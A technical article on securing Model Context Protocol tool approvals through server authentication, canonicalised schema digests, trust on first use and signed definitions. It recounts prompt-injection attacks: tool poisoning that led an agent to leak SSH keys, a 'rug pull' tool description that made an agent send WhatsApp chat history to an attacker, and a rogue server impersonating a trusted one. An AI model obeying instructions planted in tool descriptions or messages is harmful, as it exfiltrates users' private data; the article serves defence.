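# Binding approved AI tools to authenticated servers and schema digests, and detecting changed or new tools

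## How AI applications discover and approve tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open protocol that AI applications use to find and call tools offered by other programs. A tool is a function that a language model can request, such as searching a database, reading a file or sending a message. According to *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, the AI company Anthropic introduced the protocol in November 2024, and platforms including Claude, GitHub Copilot and the code editor Cursor had adopted it by early 2026.

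A person who connects an AI application to an outside server usually approves the server and its tools once. MCP doesn't prevent the server's operator from later rewriting a tool's description, adding a new tool, or changing the code behind a tool without changing its description. One remedy is for the application to tie each approval to a server whose identity it has checked itself, and to store a fingerprint of each approved tool's definition to compare with what the server offers later. How well this works depends on how MCP passes tool descriptions and requests to use tools between programs.

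### Hosts, servers and transports

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes three roles: host, client and server. The host is the AI application. It coordinates the model, keeps the conversation, enforces consent and handles the user's decisions about what to authorise. It also runs a separate client to communicate with each server. A server is a local process or remote service that offers tools. By design, a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. This separation applies to the connections but not to the model, which can receive descriptions from several servers together.

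Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) describes two standard transports for carrying messages. With stdio, the client launches the server as a subprocess and exchanges lines of text with it over standard input and output. With Streamable HTTP, the server runs independently, often on someone else's computer, and the client sends each message as an HTTP POST request to a single address. The messages mean the same thing on both transports, but approving a stdio server involves approving a command that starts a program, while approving a remote server involves approving an address. The remote server's operator can replace the program behind that address without touching the user's machine.

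Suppose a company's support staff use an AI application that connects over Streamable HTTP to a ticketing server run by an outside vendor. An administrator has looked at the server's three tools and approved them all.

| Tool | What it does | Required argument |
|---|---|---|
| `search_tickets` | Finds tickets that contain given words | `query` |
| `read_ticket` | Returns one ticket with its comments | `ticket_id` |
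| `export_records` | Returns all tickets of one project as a CSV file | `project_id` |

The first two tools return a small amount of data per call. `export_records` can export a project's whole history in one call, so an unnoticed change to it would probably harm the company most.

### One exchange, from list to call

The client first sends the server a request named `tools/list`. The server answers with a list of tool definitions, one JSON object for each tool. The definition of `export_records` might look like this:

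```json
{
  "name": "export_records",
  "description": "Export all tickets of one project as a CSV file. Use only when the user asks for an export.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "project_id": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "The project whose tickets to export"
      }
    },
    "required": ["project_id"]
  }
}
```

The `inputSchema` field holds a JSON Schema, a standard notation for the shape of data. Here it requires one string. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) also allows a definition to include a display title, icons, a schema for the tool's output, and annotations that describe its behaviour. Clients must treat the annotations as untrusted unless they trust the server. The set of tools listed may change over time and may differ between callers with different permissions.

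The host then passes the definitions to the model along with the user's message. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* explains that the model returns the name of a tool and a set of arguments, and that the application, not the model, executes the call and sends the result back to the model. An application with many tools can also defer some definitions and load them only when the model searches for them.

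If a support agent asks for an export of the project "atlas", the model returns `export_records` with `atlas` as the project. At this point the host may ask the user to confirm. The specification recommends, without requiring, that a human always be able to deny a call. So a host can ask for two different kinds of consent: a standing approval of the server and its tools, and a confirmation of one particular call. If the call goes ahead, the client sends the server this:

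```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "export_records",
    "arguments": { "project_id": "atlas" },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": { "name": "support-desk", "version": "3.2" },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {},
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28"
    }
  }
}
```

The `_meta` block reflects a change in MCP's revision of 28 July 2026, which removed the opening handshake and sessions of earlier versions. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), every request now carries its own protocol version and client capabilities, meaning the optional features that the client supports. The previous revision, Model Context Protocol (2025), has the same sequence of listing, selecting and calling tools, and the same main fields in a tool definition. Hosts will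 encounter both revisions for some time. Programs built with the official TypeScript software kit keep using the 2025-era protocol unless their developers opt in to the new one, according to the kit's guide, Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*.

### A definition is an interface and an instruction

The definition of `export_records` is an interface that tells a programmer the function's name and the input it accepts, but the model receives it as text in the prompt. Anthropic's *Define tools* says that the company's programming interface builds a system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the conversation) from the tool definitions, the tool settings and the developer's own system prompt. OpenAI also inserts function definitions into the system message, in a syntax it has trained its models on.

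Tool descriptions are supposed to steer the model. Anthropic calls detailed descriptions "by far the most important factor in tool performance" and advises developers to explain when the model should and should not use a tool, as the second sentence of the `export_records` description does. A host therefore can't protect itself by removing everything that looks like an instruction, because well-written descriptions contain many instructions. The model also reads the descriptions nested inside the input schema, as Shen and colleagues point out.

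None of this is alarming when developers write their own tool definitions. With MCP, whoever operates the server supplies the definitions, and they can end up in the same privileged place.

*MCP Security Notification* (April 2025), by the security company Invariant Labs, gave the name "tool poisoning" to hiding instructions in a tool description. In the company's test, a tool that supposedly added two numbers had a description that led Cursor's agent to read the user's private SSH keys, which give access to remote machines, and pass them to the server in a spare parameter. Cursor asked for confirmation, but its dialog did not show the full input.

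### Nothing ties a call to the approved definition

Model Context Protocol's *v2026_07_28*, the reference page for message types in the official Python SDK, lists the parameters of a `tools/call` request as a name, arguments, the metadata block and two fields for calls that pause to collect more input. No field refers to the tool's version or a digest of its definition. When a request names `export_records`, the server runs whatever tool it currently has under that name.

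The request that lists the tools and the request that calls one may reach different instances of the server. Under the July revision of the Model Context Protocol, any request can land on any server instance behind an ordinary load balancer (Model Context Protocol, 2026). This helps operators, but it also means that during a software update, an old instance could answer `tools/list` and a new one could carry out the call.

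Some mismatches are discovered by accident. If the ticketing vendor adds a second required argument to `export_records`, a call that follows the old definition should fail, because servers must validate their inputs. Clients should then pass the error to the model so that it can correct its arguments and try again. When a server requires certain arguments to be copied into HTTP headers and those headers are missing or wrong, Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) advises the client to fetch the tool list again, look for changes to the input schema, and retry. Both rules make software more reliable, but neither brings the change to the attention of the person who approved the tool.

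Adding a digest field to `tools/call` would let honest servers reject calls based on an outdated definition, but a hostile server would accept any digest. The host therefore has to compare digests before the model sees the definition.

### The WhatsApp demonstration

Invariant Labs uses the term "rug pull" for a change that a malicious server makes to a tool's description after the client has approved it. Its *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (7 April 2025) demonstrates a rug pull against Cursor.

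The agent was connected to two servers. One was an ordinary WhatsApp server that could list chats and send messages, and the researchers did not modify it. They controlled the other, which offered a single tool, `get_fact_of_the_day`. The tool took no arguments and was described as returning a random fact. The user saw and approved this harmless version at installation.

On its second launch, the server sent a new description for the same tool, which kept its name and still took no arguments. The new description contained instructions for the model to send any WhatsApp message to a number chosen by the attacker and to include the user's earlier messages. The agent complied, and the researchers could extract all the chat history in the model's context. The agent did not need to call the fact-of-the-day tool, because the tool's description was already in the prompt. Invariant Labs therefore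 dismisses sandboxing the malicious server as a defence.

No new approval prompt appeared because clients had no step for approving a changed tool again. Some showed the description at installation but did not notify users when it changed, so the old approval carried over to the new text. The user did see the regular confirmation for sending a message. It named the trusted WhatsApp tool, whose definition had not changed, and showed a raw phone number and what looked like a short greeting. The stolen history was in the same field as the greeting, so far to the right that the user would have had to scroll to see it.

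This demonstration came from one company, which sold security products for AI agents, and it used the clients of April 2025. The post gives no success rate, so readers can't judge from it how often such an attack would work. One clear case is still enough to establish that an approval could remain in effect after the description it was based on had changed.

In a second experiment in the same post, Invariant Labs removed the malicious server and sent the user a WhatsApp message containing instructions. When the agent listed the user's chats, it read the message and leaked the user's contacts. The researchers found this version slightly harder to carry out, but it required no change to any tool definition, so comparing definitions would not have detected it.

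### Digests, canonicalisation and trust on first use

Invariant Labs recommended that clients defend against rug pulls by pinning the version of a server and its tools, and by using a hash or checksum to verify a tool's description before executing the tool. A hash, or digest, is a fixed-length fingerprint of data. SHA-256, the usual choice, produces a 256-bit digest from an input of any practical length. The same input always gives the same digest, changing one character gives a very different one, and nobody has published a practical way to construct two different inputs with the same digest.

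MCP's own software provides a harmless example of a changed schema digest. The Python reference page records the SHA-256 digest of the schema file behind it, which begins `e00f6752`. Another build of Model Context Protocol's *v2026_07_28* records a digest beginning `ed1ad4ba` for a file of the same name, so the file changed between the two builds. The digests don't show whether the change was a new rule or a stray blank line.

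Blank lines matter because JSON allows many spellings of the same object. These two are equivalent:

```json
{"name":"read_ticket","title":"Read ticket"}
{ "title": "Read ticket", "name": "read_ticket" }
```

Their bytes differ, so their digests differ, and a host that hashed the raw text would raise an alarm whenever a server's software wrote its fields in another order. Canonicalisation prevents this. Before hashing, the host rewrites the JSON in one fixed form, with sorted keys, no optional spaces, and a single way of writing each number and character. If *T* is the definition at approval, *C* the canonicalisation and *H* the hash function, the host stores

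*d* = *H*(*C*(*T*))

and later accepts a definition *T′* only if *H*(*C*(*T′*)) = *d*. Canonicalisation removes differences of notation and nothing else. If the vendor corrects a spelling mistake in a description, the digest still changes. The host also has to decide which fields go into *T*. In the WhatsApp case a digest of the name and input schema alone would have missed the attack, which lay entirely in the description.

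Trust on first use means storing what a server presented at approval and holding the server to that record afterwards. Package managers do something similar. When a developer installs a package, the package manager can write a lock file that records the exact version and a digest of the download. Later installations compare what they fetch with the lock file and stop if the digests disagree. *MCPGuard* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of MCP security, notes that signatures and hash checks can validate code and binaries, but MCP has no mechanism for verifying the integrity of the descriptions that the model acts on. The host, or a program in front of it, has to supply one. Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* describes a scanner that hashes installed tools to detect changes. Trail of Bits' *Model Context Protocol* advertises the security firm's wrapper, with "trust-on-first-use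 pinning" and manual approval for updates.

MCP tool digests offer weaker protection than a lock file in two respects. A package's digest covers the code that will run, but a tool's digest covers only a description of code that runs elsewhere, and the operator can replace that code without changing the description. Also, a developer who distrusts a new version of a package can usually keep installing the old one, whereas the ticketing company can refuse the vendor's new `export_records` but cannot keep calling the old one once the vendor has withdrawn it.

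Trust on first use also doesn't detect a tool that is malicious from the start. If the administrator had approved the fact-of-the-day tool with its malicious description already in place, the host would have stored that description's digest and matched it on every later launch.

In the ticketing example, the host stores three digests at approval, for `search_tickets`, `read_ticket` and `export_records`, along with the details of the server that presented them. When it next fetches the tool list, it canonicalises and hashes each definition and compares the result with the digest stored under that tool's name. If the digests match, the model receives the text the administrator approved. A mismatch means the definition has changed, and a name with no stored digest belongs to a tool the administrator has never seen.

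## What a client can record and authenticate about a server

A digest stored under the tool name `export_records` can show that the tool's definition hasn't changed, but not which server supplied it. Another server can offer a tool with the same name and definition, and its digest will match. So the host has to store each digest with facts about the server, at least one of which has to come from a source other than that server.

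### The approval record

When the administrator approves the ticketing server, the host could store the following record. D1 to D4 stand for digests.

```json
{
  "endpoint": "https://mcp.ticketing.example/mcp",
  "transport": "streamable-http",
  "protocolRevision": "2026-07-28",
  "serverInfo": { "name": "ticketing", "version": "4.1.0" },
  "capabilities": { "tools": {} },
  "authorizationIssuer": "https://login.ticketing.example",
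  "algorithms": { "digest": "SHA-256", "canonicalisation": "RFC 8785" },
  "tools": {
    "search_tickets": "D1",
    "read_ticket": "D2",
    "export_records": "D3"
  },
  "instructions": "D4",
  "approvedBy": "admin@support.example",
  "approvedAt": "2026-12-01T09:30:00Z"
}
```

RFC 8785 is a standard for writing JSON in one fixed form. The record should name its algorithms because a host may one day have to replace one and find every record that relied on it. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026) announced that each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. It did not name the affected algorithms.

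| Field | Who supplies it | What checks it | What a change means |
|---|---|---|---|
| `endpoint` | The administrator, in the host's configuration | TLS, for a remote address | A different server, which needs its own approval |
| `transport` | The host's configuration | The host, which opens the connection itself | A remote service has replaced a local program, or the reverse |
| `protocolRevision` | The client proposes it and the server accepts or refuses | Each exchange of messages | An upgrade or a fallback to older rules |
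| `serverInfo` | The server | Nothing | Usually a software update |
| `capabilities` | The server | Nothing, until the client tries a feature | The server offers more or fewer kinds of content |
| `authorizationIssuer` | The server names it, and the issuer's own metadata confirms it | The client, during login | A new login provider, or tampering with the server |
| `tools` | The server sends definitions and the host computes digests | Digest comparison | A changed, new or withdrawn tool |
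| `instructions` | The server sends text and the host computes the digest | Digest comparison | New text for the model |
| `approvedBy`, `approvedAt` | The host | The host's own login and clock | Someone has made a new approval |

The `instructions` entry covers text that the tool digests don't include. A server can send a general note on how to use the server, which Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026) describes as natural-language guidance for language models. If the host passes the note to the model, the server's operator has another way to send text to the model, and could change the note without changing D1, D2 or D3.

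A host should compare capabilities for a similar reason. The entry `"tools": {}` means that the ticketing server offers only tools. If it later adds `resources`, which are documents or data for the model to read, or the MCP Apps extension, which lets a server supply user interface pages, new kinds of content could reach the application without a change to any tool. A host should ask about such an addition, but it can probably just log a removal.

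A change in the server's version number is weaker evidence. The vendor can replace the code of `export_records` and still report version 4.1.0, or release 4.1.1 only to correct a typo. If a host compared digests only when the version changed, the vendor would decide when comparisons happen.

The record also needs protection, because any program that can edit it can approve a tool. A local server normally runs with the user's permissions, so it could rewrite a record stored as an ordinary file in the user's home directory. A company can avoid this by keeping its records on a machine that the servers cannot write to.

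### When a client obtains each field

Under revision 2025-11-25, a client begins with an `initialize` request that states its protocol version and capabilities. The server replies with a version, its capabilities, its name and version number and, optionally, its instructions. The client then confirms with a notification and requests the list of tools. Before the July release, Model Context Protocol required the two sides to agree on a single version during this exchange. Every client therefore received most of what it could record about the server in one reply, whether or not it saved any of it.

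Revision 2026-07-28 has no such reply. A client can send `tools/list` or even `tools/call` as its opening message. To learn about the server beforehand, it can call a new method, `server/discover`, which servers must implement but clients need not use. The ticketing server's result might be:

```json
{
  "resultType": "complete",
  "supportedVersions": ["2026-07-28", "2025-11-25"],
  "capabilities": { "tools": {} },
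  "instructions": "Use these tools for support tickets only.",
  "ttlMs": 3600000,
  "cacheScope": "private",
  "_meta": {
    "io.modelcontextprotocol/serverInfo": { "name": "ticketing", "version": "4.1.0" }
  }
}
```

The `ttlMs` and `cacheScope` fields tell the client how long it may reuse the answer and whether intermediaries may store it.

| Field | Revision 2025-11-25 | Revision 2026-07-28 |
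|---|---|---|
| Endpoint and transport | From configuration, before any message | The same |
| Protocol revision | Once, in the reply to `initialize` | The client states it on every request; `server/discover` lists the options |
| Server name and version | In the reply to `initialize` | In `server/discover` and normally in every other result |
| Capabilities and instructions | In the reply to `initialize` | In `server/discover` |
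| Authorization issuer | During login | During login, with a new check on the response |
| Tool definitions | From `tools/list`, after the handshake | From `tools/list`, at any time |

A client can call every tool without calling `server/discover`, but it may then never learn the server's capabilities or instructions. A host that keeps approval records should therefore call `server/discover` at approval and whenever it compares the server with the record, although the protocol doesn't require either call.

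The recorded revision should be the one the client specified in the `tools/list` request that returned the digested definitions. One server may support both revisions at the same address. According to Model Context Protocol's *Protocol Versions*, a guide to the official Ruby software kit, the kit's transports do this without any configuration. The definitions could differ between revisions because the July revision allows more keywords in tool schemas and adds a marker that copies an argument into an HTTP header. Some digests may therefore change when a host upgrades its client, even if the vendor has changed nothing. The administrator should still review the new definitions, but the recorded revision suggests a harmless explanation.

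A change in the other direction is more worrying. Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility* (2026) uses "modern" for revisions from 2026-07-28 onwards and "legacy" for those that use a handshake. A client that supports both tries the modern form first. On stdio it sends `server/discover`, and on HTTP it sends an ordinary modern request and, if the server rejects it, reads the error body. If the modern specification defines the error, the client treats the server as modern. After any other error, it falls back to `initialize`.

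Clients may store the result across restarts and probe again if it stops working. The approval record already contains the information they need to do this. If the record has `2026-07-28` and the server now appears to be legacy, the vendor may have rolled back an update, or a faulty proxy may be returning the wrong errors. Either way, the client would be following older rules, which did not require it to validate the issuer at login. The host should ask before accepting the fallback.

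In early December 2026, the official versioning page of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) still listed 2026-07-28 as the current version. The draft changelog contained only small items, such as restoring a metadata field that the July release had dropped by mistake. Delimarsky and Soria Parra (2026), the protocol's lead maintainers, announced on 11 November in *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* that it would move to two releases a year. They were still planning the next cycle.

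The date in a version string marks the last incompatible change. Compatible updates don't change it, so `2026-07-28` can refer to several compatible revisions of the rules.

### Why serverInfo cannot serve as identity

The server's developer chooses everything in the `serverInfo` field, including the name, the version and any icon, so the field doesn't authenticate the server. In the Ruby kit, for instance, the developer passes the name as an argument when creating the server, and nothing prevents a stranger from entering the ticketing vendor's name.

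Under the Model Context Protocol specification, `serverInfo` is intended for display, logging and debugging. The protocol does not verify it, and clients should not rely on it for security decisions. When tools from several servers have the same name, clients should add a prefix that identifies the server, but they should not take that prefix from `serverInfo` because it isn't unique.

In *hardened-mcp-server*, a personal learning project built on the July revision, the developer jkelly-dev1 tested what happens when a host ignores this advice. The test used two real servers running over stdio, and the operator had approved a tool on one of them. The other, a rogue server, reported the trusted server's name and offered a byte-identical definition of the approved tool. The project then looked up the rogue server's tool in two stores of approvals, one keyed by the name a server reported and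 the other by the command the host had used to launch it.

| Approvals filed under | Trusted server | Rogue server |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported name | Match | Match |
| Host's launch command | Match | No approval on file |

When the host filed approvals under names, it applied an existing approval to the rogue server, which nobody had approved. Comparing digests could not help because the definitions were the same. The host treated the rogue server's tool as new when it filed approvals under launch commands instead.

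This is a small demonstration on local servers, but it doesn't need a large sample because the outcome follows directly from the choice of key. For a remote server, the key is the configured URL. The project's code treats a URL and a launch command as different identities, and it gives each origin one key however the user spells the URL.

A rogue server still has to get into the host's configuration, for example when a user installs it from a misleading listing or a shared project file adds it. The user would normally see an approval prompt then, but if the host stores approvals under self-reported names, a rogue server can skip the prompt by reporting an approved name. Cursor's approvals had a related weakness in 2025 because they were tied to the server's name in the configuration file and not to its launch command.

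### Remote servers

When a host connects to `https://mcp.ticketing.example/mcp`, it uses TLS, the encryption protocol behind HTTPS. The server must prove that it holds the private key for a certificate covering that domain name. This shows that the host has reached a machine authorised by whoever controls the domain, and that nobody along the way can read or alter the messages.

TLS doesn't reveal whether the domain's owner is trustworthy. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) notes that "A valid certificate for evil.example is still a valid certificate." Someone who buys a lapsed domain or breaks into the vendor's hosting account can also obtain a valid certificate.

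A URL's origin is its scheme, host name and port, which here means `https://mcp.ticketing.example`. The origin is too broad for an approval record, because several MCP servers can share one and differ only in their paths. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) defines a canonical address for each server, which includes the path when it is needed to tell servers apart. The canonical form has a lowercase scheme and host name and normally no trailing slash. A host that converts the configured address to this form before storing it will not treat a different spelling of the same address as a different server.

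Authorization is optional in MCP. If the ticketing vendor requires a login, the sequence under the July revision is as follows.

1. The client sends a request without an access token, the string that lets its holder call the server on a user's behalf. The server refuses and points to a metadata document, which names the authorization server, the service that handles logins.
2. The client fetches the authorization server's own metadata, validates it and stores the `issuer`, a URL that identifies that authorization server.
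3. The client opens the login page in the administrator's browser. Its request includes a `resource` parameter containing the MCP server's canonical address.
4. After the login, the browser returns a one-time code to the client. The authorization server should add an `iss` value, which repeats its issuer URL.
5. The client compares `iss` with the stored issuer. If they match, it exchanges the code for an access token, naming the `resource` again.

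A client uses the `resource` parameter, or resource indicator, to request a token that works only at the ticketing server, which must reject tokens meant for anyone else. Model Context Protocol (2025) made the parameter compulsory for clients in the June 2025 revision, to prevent malicious servers from obtaining access tokens that they could use at honest servers. Clients must send the parameter even if the authorization server does not support it, but the protection works only if it does. The parameter does not help the host recognise the ticketing server, because it limits where a token works but does not identify the server asking for it.

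A host that connects to many servers may also use many authorization servers, and an attacker may control one of them. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) describes the "mix-up" attack, in which the attacker tricks the client into sending it a code issued by an honest authorization server. The client prevents this with issuer validation, comparing `iss` with the stored issuer before it redeems the code.

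Unlike the server's address, the issuer must match character for character, with no normalization of capitals or slashes. If the authorization server has advertised that it sends `iss` and the value is missing, the client must reject the response. If it has not advertised this, the client accepts a response without `iss`, so the check has a gap until every authorization server sends the value. The maintainers expect to make `iss` compulsory in a future revision. The check also assumes that the client obtained the expected issuer from validated metadata.

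According to the July Model Context Protocol changelog, clients must also store the credentials that identify them to an authorization server under the issuer that granted them. If the ticketing server later names a different authorization server, the client must register again and may not reuse the old credentials, so an attacker who changed the server's metadata would not receive them. The administrator might still enter a password on a new login page, which is a good reason to keep `authorizationIssuer` in the approval record and to stop when it changes.

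Together, these checks establish that the host is connected to the address the administrator approved, through a login service it has used before, with a token that works nowhere else. They authenticate only the endpoint, so they would all still succeed if the vendor, or an intruder on the vendor's machines, replaced the code behind `export_records`.

Metere separates three questions. TLS establishes whether the host has reached the named endpoint, and the login establishes whether the user may use the server. Neither establishes whether the user's organisation has accepted that server as a provider of tools. In the ticketing example, only the administrator's approval does that.

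### Local servers

A server launched over stdio has no URL, certificate or issuer. Under the authorization rules, it should take its credentials from the environment in which it runs. If the vendor also supplied the ticketing server as a program for the company's own machines, the `endpoint` entry would have to describe that program:

```json
"endpoint": {
  "command": "/opt/ticketing/bin/ticketing-mcp",
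  "args": ["--project", "atlas"],
  "package": "ticketing-mcp@4.1.0",
  "fileDigest": "D5"
}
```

The launch command comes from the host's configuration, so the server cannot forge it. The recorded command should include the arguments, because `--project all` could give the same program access to far more data. It should also use a full path, because with a bare name such as `ticketing-mcp`, the operating system searches a list of directories and runs the first match, which could be a different program.

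But a command gives an executable's location without identifying its contents. In jkelly-dev1's project, a server updated in place keeps its identity, and the developer recommends hashing the executable for deployments that need a stronger check. This design makes some sense because the tool digests still show whether an update changed the server's tool definitions.

A package version narrows down which code a local server runs. Many users start local servers with a command that downloads and runs a package, and without a version number that command can fetch a newer release at any launch. With `ticketing-mcp@4.1.0`, the user relies on the package registry to keep serving the same files under that number. npm, the main registry for JavaScript, does not let publishers reuse a version number. However, the package's dependencies usually have ranges of acceptable versions, so two installations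 of version 4.1.0 a month apart may contain different code. A lock file, or a container image with a recorded digest, prevents most of this variation.

A file digest identifies the exact bytes of the program. The host can compute it before each launch without relying on the vendor or the registry. The digest covers nearly all the code in a self-contained executable, but if the program is a short script that loads a hundred libraries, it covers only the script, and the host would have to hash the whole installation directory. No file digest covers what the program downloads after it starts or, when a local server only forwards requests to the vendor's website, the code that handles those requests.

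Unlike with the vendor's remote server, the company can also decline an update and keep running the approved release.

### Signed tool definitions

When a tool is first approved, the host has no stored digest to compare its definition with. *ETDI* (Enhanced Tool Definition Interface; Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) addresses this by having the provider sign each tool definition with its private key. The signed document contains the tool's name, description, input and output schemas, version number and required permissions. The host checks the signature with the provider's public key before it shows the tool to the user or the model.

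If the signature is valid and the user approves, the host stores the version and a digest of the content. Bhatt and colleagues give pseudocode for later encounters:

- If the signature fails, the host rejects the tool.
- If the version is the same but the digest differs, the host logs tampering and asks the user again.
- If the version is newer, the host asks the user to approve it.
- If the version is older than the approved one, a local policy decides.

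The signature protects against impersonation better than a bare digest does. A rogue server could copy the ticketing vendor's name, but it could not sign an altered definition with the vendor's key. The signature also lets the host distinguish an update by the vendor from a change by an intruder who controls the vendor's web server but not its signing key. It does little against a vendor who turns hostile, since the vendor can sign the malicious version. The host would then discover the change from the new version or digest, as it would without a signature.

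ETDI also lets the tool definition include a hash of the backend's API contract, such as an OpenAPI file, a machine-readable description of the web interface behind the tool. Bhatt and colleagues argue that a change in the backend would change this hash and so lead to a new approval. This works only if the change affects the contract and the provider updates the hash honestly.

In Bhatt and colleagues' example of a rug pull, a wallpaper tool is approved as version 1.0. The provider then rewrites the code to search the user's documents for financial keywords and upload what it finds, without changing the version number. Such a provider would also leave the old hash in place, and the host could not detect the mismatch because it sees the hash but not the running code. The contract hash can catch careless changes by honest vendors, which is useful but much less than Bhatt and colleagues suggest.

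Each provider would have to protect a signing key, sign every new version and get its public key to hosts in some trustworthy way. Hosts would have to check signatures and ask users for approval again without wearing them out. A variant replaces the provider's signature with a signed token that is tied to one tool and version and comes from an identity provider the host already trusts. This makes it easier to revoke a compromised provider, but it adds another party. The proposal includes demonstration code based on the official Python kit, but no measurements of attacks stopped or time added. None of the changes listed for the July revision adds signatures to tool definitions, so a host cannot expect ordinary servers to supply them.

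### Attested Tool-Server Admission

Under Metere's proposal, which the MCP project tracks as Specification Enhancement Proposal 2809 (SEP-2809), a server publishes a small signed JSON document about itself at a fixed path on its own origin. The document contains a stable identifier, the publisher, a version, the identifier of a signing key, the signature and a "clearance", the most sensitive level of data that the server may receive. The signature does not cover tool definitions.

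The host keeps a trust root, which is a list of public keys that the host's own organisation has chosen, with the clearances each key may vouch for. Before treating the server as admitted, the host checks the document in a set order:

1. The document describes an MCP server and has a signature.
2. The signing key is in the trust root, has not expired and may vouch for the stated clearance.
3. The signature is valid.
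4. The clearance is high enough for the data in question.
5. If the document lists permitted hosts, the server's address is among them.

The document is public, so a rogue server can copy it and the signature will still be valid. A client can tell that the copy is in the wrong place only if the signed document lists the permitted hosts. That list is optional, but Metere recommends including it, and a client concerned about substitution should refuse documents without it.

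The host keeps a list of allowed tools for each admitted server and refuses calls to any others before sending anything. If the ticketing vendor added a `delete_tickets` tool, the model could not use it until someone put it on the list. A changed `export_records` tool would remain available, because the list contains tool names but no digests.

Metere had a language model generate 27,025 distinct tool names designed to get past a list of allowed tools, and 14,378 distinct forged documents. His implementation refused them all, but both kinds of attack had little chance of succeeding because the list requires an exact match and the model had no signing key. A smaller set of written tests was more informative. It exposed a flaw in an earlier version, which did not tie a document to its host, and Metere then added the check on permitted hosts.

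An approval record would mainly gain a better key. A host could file its digests under the signed identifier and the tool's name, and the approval would survive if the server moved to a new address. The document deliberately contains no record of the tools' schemas. Metere leaves later changes to a separate monitor, so a host that adopted SEP-2809 would still need the `tools` entries.

A server's operator would have to obtain a signature from a key that hosts already trust, publish the document and renew it when its details change. Getting thousands of hosts to agree on whose keys to accept is harder than signing a file, and the proposal leaves that to each deployment. Metere's company, Enclawed, wanted its own agent to use Google's Gmail server, which publishes no such document. Enclawed's software therefore skips the document check there and relies on a configuration entry that Enclawed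 signed itself, which fixes the server's address and lists a few tools. The ticketing company's administrator does something similar by approving a URL and three tools.

SEP-2809 was still a draft when the project's Security Interest Group adopted its charter on 13 June 2026. Model Context Protocol's *Security Charter* also lists drift after approval, tool identity across servers and supply-chain integrity as open topics, none of which has a champion. Metere's proposal already needs a correction because it lets a server deliver its document inside the reply to `initialize`, which the protocol's July revision removed. A server can still publish the document at the fixed path on its origin.

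*MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) went further than ETDI and SEP-2809 by proposing to sign every message as well as the tool definitions. It was an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards, and it expired in September 2026.

The August 2026 Model Context Protocol roadmap does not include signed definitions or server attestation among its five priority areas, and maintainers review proposals outside those areas more slowly. The roadmap's work on agent identity concerns how servers recognise the agents that call them. The working group on "Server Cards" is more relevant. It is designing metadata that a server would publish at a fixed address, so that clients could examine the server without connecting to it.

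## Which changes a tool-definition digest catches

The approval record for the ticketing server contains D3, the digest of `export_records`. Which changes D3 catches depends far more on what the host hashed than on the hash function. Two hosts could both store a SHA-256 digest for this tool and still react differently when the vendor edits it, if one hashed only the name and description and the other hashed everything the server sent.

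### Building the digest of `export_records`

A host can compute D3 in six steps:

1. Take the definition as received. The client copies the tool's JSON object out of the `tools/list` response before any library converts it. It leaves out the rest of the response, such as the request number and the caching time, which can change while the tool stays the same.
2. Choose the fields. The safest choice is to keep them all, including any that Model Context Protocol doesn't define.
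3. Resolve references inside the schema, replacing each one with the text it points to.
4. Sort the keys of every object, including nested objects.
5. Write the result as a single line without optional spaces, encoded in UTF-8.
6. Compute the SHA-256 digest of those bytes.

Resolving references matters because JSON Schema offers two ways of writing the same rule. The ticketing vendor could write the input schema of `export_records` like this:

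```json
"inputSchema": {
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "project_id": { "$ref": "#/$defs/ProjectId" }
  },
  "required": ["project_id"],
  "$defs": {
    "ProjectId": {
      "type": "string",
      "description": "The project whose tickets to export"
    }
  }
}
```

The `$ref` keyword points to a definition elsewhere in the same schema, so this version accepts the same arguments as the original. Before the July revision, MCP's type for an input schema listed only `type`, `properties` and `required`. *Tools inputSchema & outputSchema Conform to JSON Schema 2020-12* (McBride and Hungerford, 2026) proposed the change that allowed the other JSON Schema keywords, including references.

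Hosts will probably receive some schemas that use references and others that contain the full text instead. According to FastMCP's *dereference*, FastMCP, a popular Python framework for building MCP servers, replaces references with the full text by default because some clients, such as VS Code Copilot, handle references badly. A vendor that moved its server to FastMCP could therefore change the text of many schemas without changing what any tool accepts.

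A schema reference that begins with `#` starts from the root of the schema, not from the root of the tool definition. A schema can also refer to itself, for example to describe folders that contain folders, so the host has to stop expanding references at some depth. If the host ignored everything deeper, a server could change that part without changing the digest. In jkelly-dev1's *hardened-mcp-server*, differences below the limit still change the digest.

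Both versions of the `export_records` schema lead to the same line:

```json
{"description":"Export all tickets of one project as a CSV file. Use only when the user asks for an export.","inputSchema":{"properties":{"project_id":{"description":"The project whose tickets to export","type":"string"}},"required":["project_id"],"type":"object"},"name":"export_records"}
```

The SHA-256 digest of this line is D3.

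RFC 8785, the canonical form that the approval record names, covers the sorting and writing. The RFC, *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman (2020), is informational and not an official internet standard, but several open-source implementations exist. It doesn't resolve schema references, so a host that does should note this in its record, for example as "local references resolved, then RFC 8785".

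Three of RFC 8785's rules affect tool definitions:

- Lists keep their order. If a vendor reorders the names in a `required` list, the digest changes although the schema means the same.
- An object may not contain the same key twice. A host should reject a definition that does, because one parser may keep the first `description` and another the last. The host could then hash one text and give the model the other.
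- Numbers must fit the usual double-precision format. If a parser silently rounds larger numbers, schemas with maximum values of 9007199254740992 and 9007199254740993 get the same digest.

### Why a digest misses a change

The earlier formula canonicalised (*C*) and hashed (*H*) a definition. With the choice of fields, *F*, added, and with *C* now covering the resolved references, it becomes

*d* = *H*(*C*(*F*(*T*)))

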